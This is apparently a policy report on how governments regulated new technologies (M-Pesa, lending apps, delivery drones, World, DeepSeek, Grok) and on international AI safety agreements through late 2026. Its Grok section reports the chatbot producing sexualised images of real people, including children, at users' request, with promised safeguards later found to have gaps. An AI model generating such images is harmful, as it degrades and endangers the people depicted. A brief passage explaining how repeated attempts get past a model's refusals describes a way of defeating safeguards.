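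Drone projects began in Tanzania before the country had specific rules for them. One project mapped all of Zanzibar for about a tenth of the $2.5 million cost of an earlier survey by ordinary aircraft. But the aviation regulator had only one radar station, which covered a quarter of the country's airspace, and its staff worried about flights beyond the pilot's sight. The regulator tightened the rules in 2017 and again in 2019. Zipline's proposed delivery service there never started, and organisers moved a planned drone event to Rwanda.

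Zipline flourished in the country that controlled drones more tightly, where police and soldiers could shoot down unauthorised ones. Lockhart and colleagues use the comparison between the two countries to reject the idea that drone companies went to Africa because nobody regulated them there. Zipline's case is very different from Uber's move to Arizona, because Zipline needed a government that would both pay for deliveries and keep other drones out of the way.

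### What separated the good outcomes from the bad one

| | M-Pesa | App lending | Delivery drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use took off | 2007 | Mid-2010s | 2016 |
| First binding rules that fit the service | 2011 act, 2014 regulations | 2021 act, 2022 regulations | 2018 regulations |
| Delay | Over four years | About seven years | Just over a year |
| What the regulator could see | Monthly figures, planned new services | Very little | Every flight |
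| Number of operators | One dominant company | Hundreds | One company |
| Power under existing law | General and untested | None over lending without deposits | Aviation law |
| Measured effect | Less poverty | No measure, many reports of abuse | Less waste, fewer deaths |

The two services that went well each had one visible operator. Kenya's central bank could call Safaricom with a question, and Rwanda's regulator could follow every Zipline drone. The central bank could not oversee hundreds of lenders this way, and closing one lending app would have left the others in business.

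Relying on one company also has drawbacks. Zain, a rival phone company, complained that the central bank favoured Safaricom. Lockhart and colleagues warn that exclusive air routes may leave a few companies in control of drone deliveries. In 2008, central bank staff were already asking what would happen if applicants lacked Safaricom's size and reputation, a problem that later proved serious with the loan apps.

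An able regulator seems necessary, but the Kenyan cases show that it is not enough. The same institution dealt with both M-Pesa and the loan apps, and it was no less competent when it dealt with the apps. Tanzania's experience suggests that weak capacity can also deprive a country of a technology's benefits, because its regulator restricted flights in response to a risk it could not monitor.

An existing legal power that a regulator can use before the legislature acts is the least clear of the three conditions. Rwanda had such a power in aviation law, but Kenya's central bank had none over the loan apps. With M-Pesa, the bank had a vague, untested power, yet oversight worked fairly well because Safaricom wanted the letter. The company was about to invest heavily, and a dispute with the central bank could have ruined the launch.

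Another explanation, that companies accept oversight when they need something from the state, fits all three cases at least as well. Safaricom needed reassurance from the state, and Zipline needed a contract, land and airspace, so both had a reason to report to officials and accept conditions. The app lenders needed only a place in an app store and a way to send money, so they had little reason to approach the government. If this is right, a regulator should attach its conditions to something companies cannot do without, such as a payment account.

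Three cases are too few to prove any of these explanations. In both good cases, the operators were few and visible, and they needed something from the state. The app lenders differed on both counts, so we cannot tell which difference mattered more. The type of product may matter too. Safaricom earned fees when customers used M-Pesa and trusted it, while a lender could make money by frightening borrowers into repaying.

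The choice of cases is also biased. People write about M-Pesa and Zipline because they succeeded. A payment service that launched with a letter like M-Pesa's and then lost its customers' money would be much less famous. Some of the evidence comes from people with an interest in the outcome. The central bank helped write the account of its own decision, and the article in The New Times that praises Rwanda's drone rules is by Zipline's head of regulatory affairs for Africa.

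A better test would include failed services, even those that had closed. Suri and Jack report that 271 mobile money services were operating in 93 countries by the end of 2015. Researchers could record how each regulator treated a service at its launch, then compare the number of users, losses and complaints five years later.

### Could AI repeat the success of mobile money?

Supporters of leapfrogging often cite M-Pesa. Landry Signé argues in the Brookings article on financial services that Africa, with more than half of the world's mobile money accounts, can use AI to bring more people into the financial system. One of his examples is M-KOPA, a Kenyan company that uses AI to manage the risk of lending to people without bank accounts. Such loans could help people with no credit history, but Kenya's experience with loan apps shows that lending can also spread quickly with very little protection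 for borrowers.

Ajay Banga, the president of the World Bank, is less sure about leapfrogging. When asked in October 2025 whether developing countries could leap into AI as Africa had leapt into mobile money, he replied, "I'm not certain that is completely clear to me," according to GovInsider's *Everyone is betting on leapfrogging AI*. He explained that large AI models need a great deal of computing power and electricity. At Davos in January 2026, he added data and skilled staff to these requirements and said that few countries outside the developed world, apart from perhaps India and China, had all four, NDTV reported.

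Banga's doubt is mainly about building and running large models. He is much more hopeful about "small AI", such as the phone apps that farmers in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh use to identify crop diseases. A country can use AI without building its own models, just as Kenyans could use M-Pesa without designing its software. Leapfrogging has always depended on some earlier technology, as M-Pesa did on the phones and networks that Kenya already had.

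Brookings' *Why Africa should sequence, not rush into AI*, part of a 2026 report, goes further than Banga and says the greatest risk for Africa is "joining it too early". It recommends that governments establish rules for data, invest in basics such as digital identity and payments, and test AI in small trials before expanding its use. The main worry is jobs, because nearly 12 million Africans enter the labour market each year but only about 3 million formal jobs are created. If AI replaces workers in call centres and back offices before other jobs exist, unemployment could rise.

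Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi support part of this argument, since they already had electronic records and regular audits when they introduced an AI tool. The Brookings article treats M-Pesa as another foundation that countries need before AI, but M-Pesa supports the argument less clearly because Kenya built it without waiting for a payments law. Waiting until every record is digital would also delay the benefits of a good tool.

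Governments also can't decide when every use of AI begins. A health ministry can decide when its hospitals start using AI, but employers and call centres make their own decisions, and anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot without asking the government. Only 38% of Africans are online, so slow internet growth will limit use there for a while, but that limit isn't a policy.

Mohamed Shareef, a former minister in the Maldives, argues in GovInsider that poorer countries could design better AI rules from the start, because they have few old computer systems to replace and no large AI companies to protect. Rwanda's drone rules offer some support, because officials wrote them before there was a large domestic industry to object. But Kenya also had few established app lenders to protect in the mid-2010s, and it still took about seven years to license them. A country without an AI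 industry may also have few people who know enough about AI to regulate it.

AI products differ in how closely they match the earlier cases. A diagnostic tool that a government buys for its hospitals is most like Zipline's drones, because the ministry can require regular error reports in the contract. A chatbot that people use on their own phones is more like a loan app, although the most popular chatbots come from a few large companies that officials can identify. Those companies may need little from a small country, so its officials would have less to bargain with than Kenya's central bank had with Safaricom.

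## What happened when AI and biometric services arrived before rules?

World, DeepSeek and Grok signed up large numbers of people before regulators had settled whether the services were legal. Governments then restricted them, mostly through rules on personal data, telecoms equipment and online content rather than AI laws. The companies made changes in response, but most applied only in the country that had demanded them.

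### World's iris scans

World, called Worldcoin until 2024 and co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, offers people a digital identity meant to prove that they are human. A device called the Orb scans their irises, and in return the project has given them its own cryptocurrency. World began collecting data in Kenya in May 2021, according to *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi.

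Kenya's data protection commissioner first intervened on 23 June 2022, when her office told the companies behind World to restrict their use of Kenyans' data until they had given a lawful basis for it or 60 days had passed. The companies replied that they would carry on, according to the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025).

World formally launched in July 2023, and more than 350,000 Kenyans, about a quarter of its users worldwide, registered within a week. Each received tokens worth about 7,000 shillings, or $50. On 28 July the commissioner urged people to be careful, and on 2 August the government suspended the project. A Nairobi court then ordered World to stop processing new biometric data until the court had heard a case against the company, as JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023)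 reported. In September, the commissioner cancelled the company's registration.

Five civil society groups, including the Law Society of Kenya, took World to the High Court, and in May 2025 they won most of what they asked for. Judge Roselyne Aburili found that the companies had processed sensitive data without valid registration, a proper risk assessment or permission to send the data abroad. They had also used the Orb without the approval that Kenya's 2010 telecoms regulations require for communications equipment.

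Her main objection concerned consent, which Kenyan law requires people to give freely and with a clear understanding of what they are agreeing to. She held that World had sidestepped this requirement by "luring desperate and poor Kenyans with cryptocurrency tokens". In some cases, Orb operators had installed the app and accepted the terms on behalf of users.

The groups had to overcome two procedural objections that could have ended the case. World argued that they should have complained to the commissioner first, but only people whose data a company has processed can make such a complaint, so the judge let the groups sue directly. World also argued that nobody had properly served court papers on its companies, which were registered in the United States, Germany, the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands. The judge disagreed because their Kenyan agents had received the papers and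 their lawyers had taken part in the case for months without complaint. World needed people in Kenya to operate its Orbs, which made it easier to sue than a company that only offers an app.

The court gave World seven days to erase the Kenyan data under the commissioner's supervision. Her office later said the company had done so, according to RegTech Africa's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans’ biometric data after court ruling*. By then, World had held some of the scans for about four years. The commissioner's office had also asked another court for orders to help it check whether the data were secure. The companies opposed the request, partly because a similar case was already under way (Kenya Law, 2024).

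Regulators in other countries restricted the same project over the next two years. Spain's data protection agency ordered World to stop scanning in March 2024, after complaints that it informed people poorly, scanned children and made it hard to withdraw consent. The agency used an emergency power in EU data protection law because the regulator in Bavaria, where World's German company is based, had the main responsibility. Portugal also ordered World to stop later that month. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority banned World from paying for iris scans, about two months after the project launched there. Indonesia suspended World in May 2025 over problems with its local partner's registration as an online service provider.

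It is hard to tell how much these regulators learned from one another. EU authorities have formal procedures for sharing cases, so Spain, Portugal and Bavaria certainly knew what the others were doing. Brazil and Kenya both concluded that payment undermined consent, but their data protection laws resemble the EU's, so they could have reached that view independently. European influence is clearer in the Kenyan judgment, which discusses *Orange România*, a 2020 ruling by the EU's highest court that a company could not prove consent by pointing to a box its own staff had ticked. The Kenyan judge faced a very similar problem with the Orb operators.

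World may also have shifted its recruitment from countries that stopped it to countries that had not. It launched in Brazil after stopping scans in Spain and Portugal, and in several American cities in May 2025. But World aimed to sign up people everywhere from the start, so it would probably have opened in these places anyway. Brazil was also not an obviously lenient choice, since its authority acted much faster than Kenya's had. Comparing monthly sign-ups in each country before and after every suspension would be a better test.

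### DeepSeek's app

DeepSeek's free chatbot app rose to the top of download charts in many countries in January 2025. On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese company what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. The companies behind the app answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, though the app had already disappeared from Italian app stores.

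The authority had taken similar action against ChatGPT in 2023. OpenAI, which already had paying customers in Europe and wanted more, gave users more information about its use of their data, added an age check and restored the service within a month. DeepSeek offered its app free and had no office in the EU, so Italian officials had much less leverage over it.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission had more success. It began an inspection in January, and DeepSeek followed its advice to halt new downloads from 15 February, according to Asia Business Daily. People who had already installed the app could keep using it. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reported that DeepSeek acknowledged it had not paid enough attention to South Korean privacy law.

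The withdrawal was voluntary, but DeepSeek had reasons to cooperate. It came after investigators noticed the app silently contacting servers owned by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. The commission had also already acted against companies that sent data abroad. In 2024 it fined the shopping site AliExpress 1.97 billion won. In a case involving the payment company Kakao Pay, it treated an illegal transfer of data to China as grounds for making a company delete an AI model.

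The commission announced on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent users' device information and the text of their prompts to companies in China and the United States without proper consent, according to MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025). Users also could not refuse to let DeepSeek train AI on what they typed. DeepSeek had lacked safeguards for the data of children under 14, but it had added age checks and fixed several security flaws by the time of the announcement, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

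The commission told DeepSeek to find a legal basis for sending data abroad, delete the prompts it had already transferred and explain its practices more clearly. It also recommended appointing a representative in South Korea whom officials could contact. If DeepSeek accepted the recommendations within ten days, they would have the force of an official correction order, and the company would have to report on its progress within 60 days. DeepSeek could decide when to resume downloads.

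DeepSeek resumed app downloads in South Korea on 28 April, with a revised privacy policy in Korean. Lee (2025), in *DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance*, reports that the company had accepted the recommendations, while Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* says it had accepted only some. Both articles appeared well before the company's progress report was due.

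These terms dealt with personal data, because that is what the commission regulates. They did not require DeepSeek to test whether its model would help someone commit fraud. They also applied only to DeepSeek's own service, not to copies of its open-weight model. Microsoft and other American companies were offering the model on their own servers within days of its release. South Koreans who used those services did not send prompts to DeepSeek, so the privacy problem largely disappeared, but any weakness in the model's safeguards remained.

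People in many other countries kept using DeepSeek's own app. Taiwan and Australia barred it from government devices in February 2025 but let the public use it. Microsoft later estimated that usage in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions.

### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and built into his social network, X. In late December 2025, X users began asking it to undress people in photographs, and it often generated the images publicly. The victims included children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok made at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. It also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly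 users by the end of that year.

India's IT ministry acted quickly, ordering X on 2 January 2026 to review Grok's technology, procedures and management. The ministry found X's first reply inadequate, and X then promised to comply with Indian law and blocked about 3,500 items, according to government sources quoted in LexisNexis' *X ‘accepts its mistake’, assures it will comply with Indian laws* (2026).

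X's first worldwide response was to limit image editing to paying users. TechSpot (2026) found that the limit stopped free users only when they replied publicly to Grok, and that they could still edit images on X's website or in its app.

Indonesia announced an investigation on 7 January and blocked Grok on 10 January. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026), Indonesia relied on a 2020 regulation that makes online services responsible for keeping prohibited material off their systems. Malaysia blocked Grok a day later and hired lawyers to prepare a case. On 12 January, the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, a 2023 law on harmful online content.

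DW quotes two limits that X announced on 14 January. Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, for any user anywhere. X would also stop users from generating such images of real people, but only in places where they are illegal, including the UK.

The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January and lifted the block five days later, when a cybercrime official said his agency had checked xAI's safeguards and was satisfied, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). Malaysia restored access the same week, after meeting X's representatives. Its regulator said X had added safety measures but did not specify them, The Jakarta Post (2026) reported. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after X sent a letter listing the steps it had taken, including restrictions on certain features. The ministry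 promised to keep testing these measures and to block Grok again if they failed, according to VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*.

The promised safeguards had gaps. Grok's platform was still hosting explicit fake images of famous women in June, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

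The European and British cases are still open. On 26 January, the European Commission began a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks of Grok's features before adding them, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. She argues that they should have, because Grok is either part of X or closely connected to it, and that letting platforms choose what to leave out of their risk assessments makes those assessments much weaker.

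In October, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's handling of illegal content. It had found that some users could see pornography without proving their age. X fixed this, but Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the flaw had little to do with the reports about Grok. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

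Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines closed their cases within about three weeks by accepting X's assurances, while the UK and the EU have spent more than ten months gathering evidence. A quick block protects people while the abuse is happening, which a fine years later cannot do. But governments that restore a service after a letter and a meeting depend on their own later checks, which are hard to do well when the company can change the model at any time.

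### The cases compared

The table shows one country for each service. "First official act" means the first formal step against the company, which may have come well before anyone stopped the service.

| | World in Kenya | DeepSeek in South Korea | Grok in Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread began | May 2021, with mass sign-up in July 2023 | January 2025 | Late December 2025 |
| First official act | Order to restrict processing, June 2022 | Inspection, January 2025 | Investigation, 7 January 2026 |
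| Delay | Almost 13 months | Less than a month | About two weeks |
| Law used | Data protection, telecoms equipment rules | Data protection | 2020 regulation on online services |
| What the company changed | Stopped scanning, erased Kenyan data | Added age checks, fixed security flaws, revised its privacy policy | Stopped some image editing worldwide, promised more safeguards |
| Did other countries follow? | Spain, Portugal and Brazil acted later, but there is little sign that they copied Kenya | Italy had acted first | Malaysia a day later, then the Philippines, which cited both |

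The last row contains only one documented case of a government responding to another's decision. The Philippine assessment of Grok mentioned the action in Indonesia and Malaysia as background to the Philippines' own. The other governments may have been reacting to the same news.

### Acting without an AI law

A government can stop an AI service without a dedicated AI law, at least when its existing laws cover the harm. Taking people's data without proper consent and spreading sexual images of them were already illegal in many places. Kenya, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and the UK had no general AI law when they acted, and South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect nine months after DeepSeek's return. Even after adopting its AI Act, the EU used data protection law against World and DeepSeek and platform law against Grok.

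But several of these existing laws were recent. Kenya passed its Data Protection Act in 2019, and the UK's duties on illegal content took effect only in March 2025, nine months before the Grok scandal. If World had arrived in Kenya in 2018, there would have been no commissioner to order it to stop and no registration to cancel. A court might still have applied the constitutional right to privacy or the telecoms rules, but only if someone had brought a case. A country without general rules for data and online services is in much the same position today.

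Older laws also leave gaps. The UK's Online Safety Act does not cover chatbots that only talk to one user at a time, do not search the web and cannot produce pornography, according to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*. If such a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, the Act would not apply, though consumer or medical law might. In the World case, Kenya's data commissioner told the court that the country's Data Protection Act needed amending to keep up with technology.

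Officials sometimes write a new rule after seeing what the old ones missed. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) explains that companies cannot put an AI system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against this, such as abuse detection. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban more than it needed to enforce the Digital Services Act. There is a good case for both, because the older law covers large platforms and the new ban also covers small, little-known apps, though it will only help if somebody looks for them.

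### Did one country's action protect people elsewhere?

The Grok case is the best evidence that action by some governments can protect people in other countries. X's limit on editing photographs applied to every user, so to the extent that it worked, it also benefited people in countries whose governments had done nothing. X introduced the limit within two weeks of India's order, two national blocks and the opening of the British investigation, so we cannot tell whether any one of them would have been enough. The story also embarrassed X worldwide, and the company might have acted under public pressure alone.

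X's other limit shows how easily a company can restrict a safeguard to certain countries. It blocked users from generating revealing images of real people only where such images are illegal, so a country without a suitable law gained nothing from it. The block also depends on the user's location, and the victim may be in another country. Malaysia's law could reduce the number of these images made in Malaysia, but somebody in a country with no such law could still make a degrading image of a Malaysian woman and post it where her colleagues would see it.

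In the other two cases, the protection mostly covered people in the country that acted. Kenya's court could order World to erase only the data it had collected in Kenya, and Brazil's ban on payment applied only in Brazil. DeepSeek's revised privacy policy and its deletion of South Korean prompts did little for users elsewhere, such as in Nigeria. Its security fixes may be an exception. Companies usually send the same update to all their users, so DeepSeek probably fixed flaws for users elsewhere when it fixed them during the South Korean inspection. But foreign journalists had already reported some of these flaws, so the company might have fixed them anyway.

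The Brussels Effect would predict this, because the measures that stayed local were the easiest to limit to one country. But some of the pressure on X came from countries much poorer than the EU.

### The cases nobody recorded

People know about these three services because regulators acted. When an official sends a company a letter, journalists report it and a court may later publish a judgment. A service may leave no public record if nobody complains or the regulator has no staff to read the complaints. A list of known cases therefore makes governments look more alert, and existing law more useful, than they usually are.

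As with mobile money, a better study would start with launches, for example by listing every country where World has set up Orbs. It might find no serious problems in some countries whose regulators did nothing, while in others it would show how long a company can operate without anyone in government noticing.

The Indonesian ministry that blocked Grok after about two weeks did not suspend World until May 2025, although recruiters had been scanning villagers' eyes in Indonesia since 2021. Anyone who looked for official action against World there in 2024 would have found none, and might have concluded that there was nothing to act on.

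## Does uneven adoption keep states from agreeing on AI safety?

Uneven adoption does not seem to stop states from signing AI safety agreements. The UAE, where most adults use AI, and Kenya, where far fewer do, both signed a call for stricter testing in September 2026. The United States and China, which host most of the leading developers, did not sign it. Unevenness causes more trouble after states sign, because many of them lack the staff to test a model or check someone else's results.

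### Three ways unevenness could block agreement

A country where few people use AI may fear that safety rules will keep adoption low. Testing a product costs about the same however many people use it. If a required test cost a developer $1 million per language, that would be one cent per user in a language with 100 million users and $10 per user in a language with 100,000. The developer might then decide not to offer the product in the smaller language.

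Late adopters may also fear that a country that hosts AI developers will use safety as a reason to keep the best models for itself. In June 2026, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models, SecurityWeek reported. French President Emmanuel Macron said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of such models, but he called the ban "strictly nationalist".

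Fast adopters with light rules worry instead that promising strict testing could drive away some of the data centres, regional offices and start-ups they attract partly by being easy places to do business. If this fear were decisive, the UAE and Singapore would avoid any text that called for mandatory tests.

States that lack the capacity to test AI models may be unable to judge what they are signing. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a criminal who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting help at least once. A government without specialists may not know to ask how often the testers repeated each request, so it could accept a weak standard or, out of caution, refuse a good one.

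The rival explanation is that the states with the most power over AI have the least interest in shared limits, regardless of how many of their citizens use AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A rule on frontier models would mostly affect companies in these two countries, and each government may fear that the other would break it.

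### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The United States and China, despite their rivalry, both attended the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The UK government also listed India, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and most of the rich democracies among the countries represented. The United States and China both joined the resulting declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause serious harm but required little of the countries that joined it.

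At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, calling for closer cooperation on "safety, innovation and inclusivity", according to the UK government. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on a longer statement, with plans to work on shared risk thresholds, meaning levels of danger that a model should not pass without adequate safeguards. The 27 included the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Kenya, Rwanda, India and the United States. China took part in the summit but did not join the statement.

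Sixteen companies also made voluntary safety commitments in Seoul. They promised to publish their own risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The group included G42, from the UAE, and Zhipu AI, from China. Zhipu AI made this commitment although the Chinese government declined to sign a milder one at the same meeting.

The agenda changed at the Paris summit in February 2025, where the statement focused on inclusive and sustainable AI, with much less on extreme risks. Over 60 governments and organisations signed it, including China, India, Kenya and Kazakhstan, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada. The United States and the UK refused, for different reasons. A British spokesperson complained of too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on national security, according to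 HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit.

The United States and China both endorsed the declaration of the February 2026 New Delhi summit. It was voluntary and focused on access to AI, skills and economic growth. Late adopters had asked for these things, and the two rivals could support them without limiting their own developers.

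A meeting on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, the same month had a very different outcome. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration on responsible military use. Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea, Ukraine and the UK signed, but the United States and China did not. Office workers' use of chatbots has almost nothing to do with military AI, so uneven adoption can hardly explain the split.

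The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the UK and the United States signed it on the first day. The treaty requires states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used, but it excludes national security. States report on their own compliance, and the treaty does not provide for inspectors who could check frontier models.

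### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In September 2026, Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb started an initiative aimed at the most capable models. Warnings from inside the industry had alarmed Støre. He said governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms manufacturers had announced they were losing control of their products, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). The week before, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had publicly warned about the speed of development.

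President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text, published on 21 September. The leaders made three demands:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
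3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would be able to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

These demands touch on all four levels of coordination but make none of them obligatory. The leaders directly asked governments for shared standards and incident reporting. It is less clear that they asked for joint testing, because they wanted independent evaluators to have access but did not propose that governments test models together. On binding limits with verification, they asked UN members only to "explore" an institution.

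The word "mandatory" also means less than it seems to. It appears in the request to companies, but a company cannot require its competitors to test their models. A legislature could, but no signatory promised to propose such a law to its own legislature.

News reports disagree on how many countries signed. The list at launch has 22 names but only 20 countries, because one signatory is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and Finland appears twice, through its president and its prime minister. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) also gives 20 countries. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) gives 22, which is probably the number of names. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21, which could come from counting Finland twice or from a late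 addition, since the text remained open to other leaders.

The 20 countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the UAE. Stanciuc names the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India as absent.

France's absence puzzled the French press, but Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* rightly warned against reading it as opposition. Personal contact between leaders seems to have influenced who joined early. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Støre texted the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Macron was discussing AI regulation with Carney around the same time, and his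 government had asked the UN Security Council to take it up. Seven weeks later, Macron presented his own text.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, nine states and nine companies signed the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which is presented as a shared commitment by governments and developers. The Government of the Netherlands published the same text, with the full list of signatories, as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer.

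Some of the commitments are more specific than anything in the Call for Control. The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, particularly cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and set up a public repository for test methods and results. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and build mechanisms to shut a model down, even during training or internal use. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

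This reaches the first level of coordination, shared standards, and partly reaches the second. A ministry in Sierra Leone could not run a large evaluation of a frontier model, but it could compare two published ones if both used the same format. On incident reporting, the signatories committed to sharing information but agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The agreement includes no binding limits or outside inspection.

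The wording also lets developers do very little. They promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing practices. The shutdown commitment covers only operations within their control, so it excludes copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded. Developers acknowledged the danger of users removing safeguards but did not say what they would do about it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the Paris Call was too weak.

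Uneven regulation also weakens the signatories' promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", because what the promise requires depends on the country. For a developer in France, the standards are those in the EU's AI Act, which it already has to obey. In Japan, they come from a law that carries no fines. In a country that has set no standards, developers have nothing to comply with until the authorities recognise someone else's.

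### Signatures, adoption and rules at home

The table shows four of these texts alongside adoption and domestic rules for nine of the countries compared earlier. The adoption figures are Microsoft's estimates for the second quarter of 2026, except those for India and China, which are for the first quarter.

| Country | AI adoption | Rules at home | Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Paris summit statement, 2025 | Call for Control at launch, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
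|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 73.3% | Light | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Singapore | 64.3% | Light | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| France | 49.6% | EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| South Korea | 40.6% | Binding act, fines on hold | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| United States | 33.0% | State laws | Yes | No | No | No |
| Germany | 32.3% | EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Japan | 24.7% | Light | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
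| India | 17.6% | Mostly light | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| China | 16.4% | Binding rules for public services | No | Yes | No | No |

The table does not suggest that fast adopters fear strict texts. The three countries in it that signed the Call for Control have an average adoption rate of 57%, compared with 30% for the six that did not. This difference is weak evidence of a link between adoption and signing, because the UAE and Singapore account for it and the table leaves out signatories with far fewer users, such as Kenya. There is no such pattern for the Paris Call.

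Domestic rules do not predict which countries sign either. Two of the four countries with light rules signed the Call for Control, and so did one of the five with binding rules. France and Germany have the same AI law, but only one of them signed in September and only the other signed in November.

A government's signature may be missing from the Paris Call because the government was not at the meeting that produced it and never had to decide whether to sign. Germany had asked for mandatory testing only weeks before, so its absence in Paris probably does not mean it had changed its mind.

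### Why Singapore signed

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, signed a text asking for mandatory tests of frontier models, though Singapore has no law requiring them. Singapore hosts no frontier developer, so American and Chinese companies would pay for the tests, and Singaporeans would be safer as a result.

Singapore would also have much to offer under such a system. If many countries required independent evaluation, they would need people who know how to do it. Singapore, which ran the models in the joint tests, has more of these people than most countries of its size.

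The government's approval rule for AI medical devices suggests that it is willing to require checks before use when a product is dangerous, and to rely on guidance for other products. Asking for tests of the most powerful models fits that approach quite well.

We therefore lack a fair test of whether the fear of losing investment keeps states from agreeing. The UAE's signature also places little burden on most of its economy, although the country does have AI developers. A stricter test would be a rule requiring Singapore's banks and hospitals to use only models that had passed an independent evaluation. They might then have to wait months for a new model while competitors abroad used it. If Singapore agreed to that, we could say with more confidence that fast adopters put safety before speed.

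### What late adopters ask for

Late adopters have signed safety texts too, but they usually want something in return. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. All 193 UN members could take part, so the governments' ranking reflects many countries that host no AI developers.

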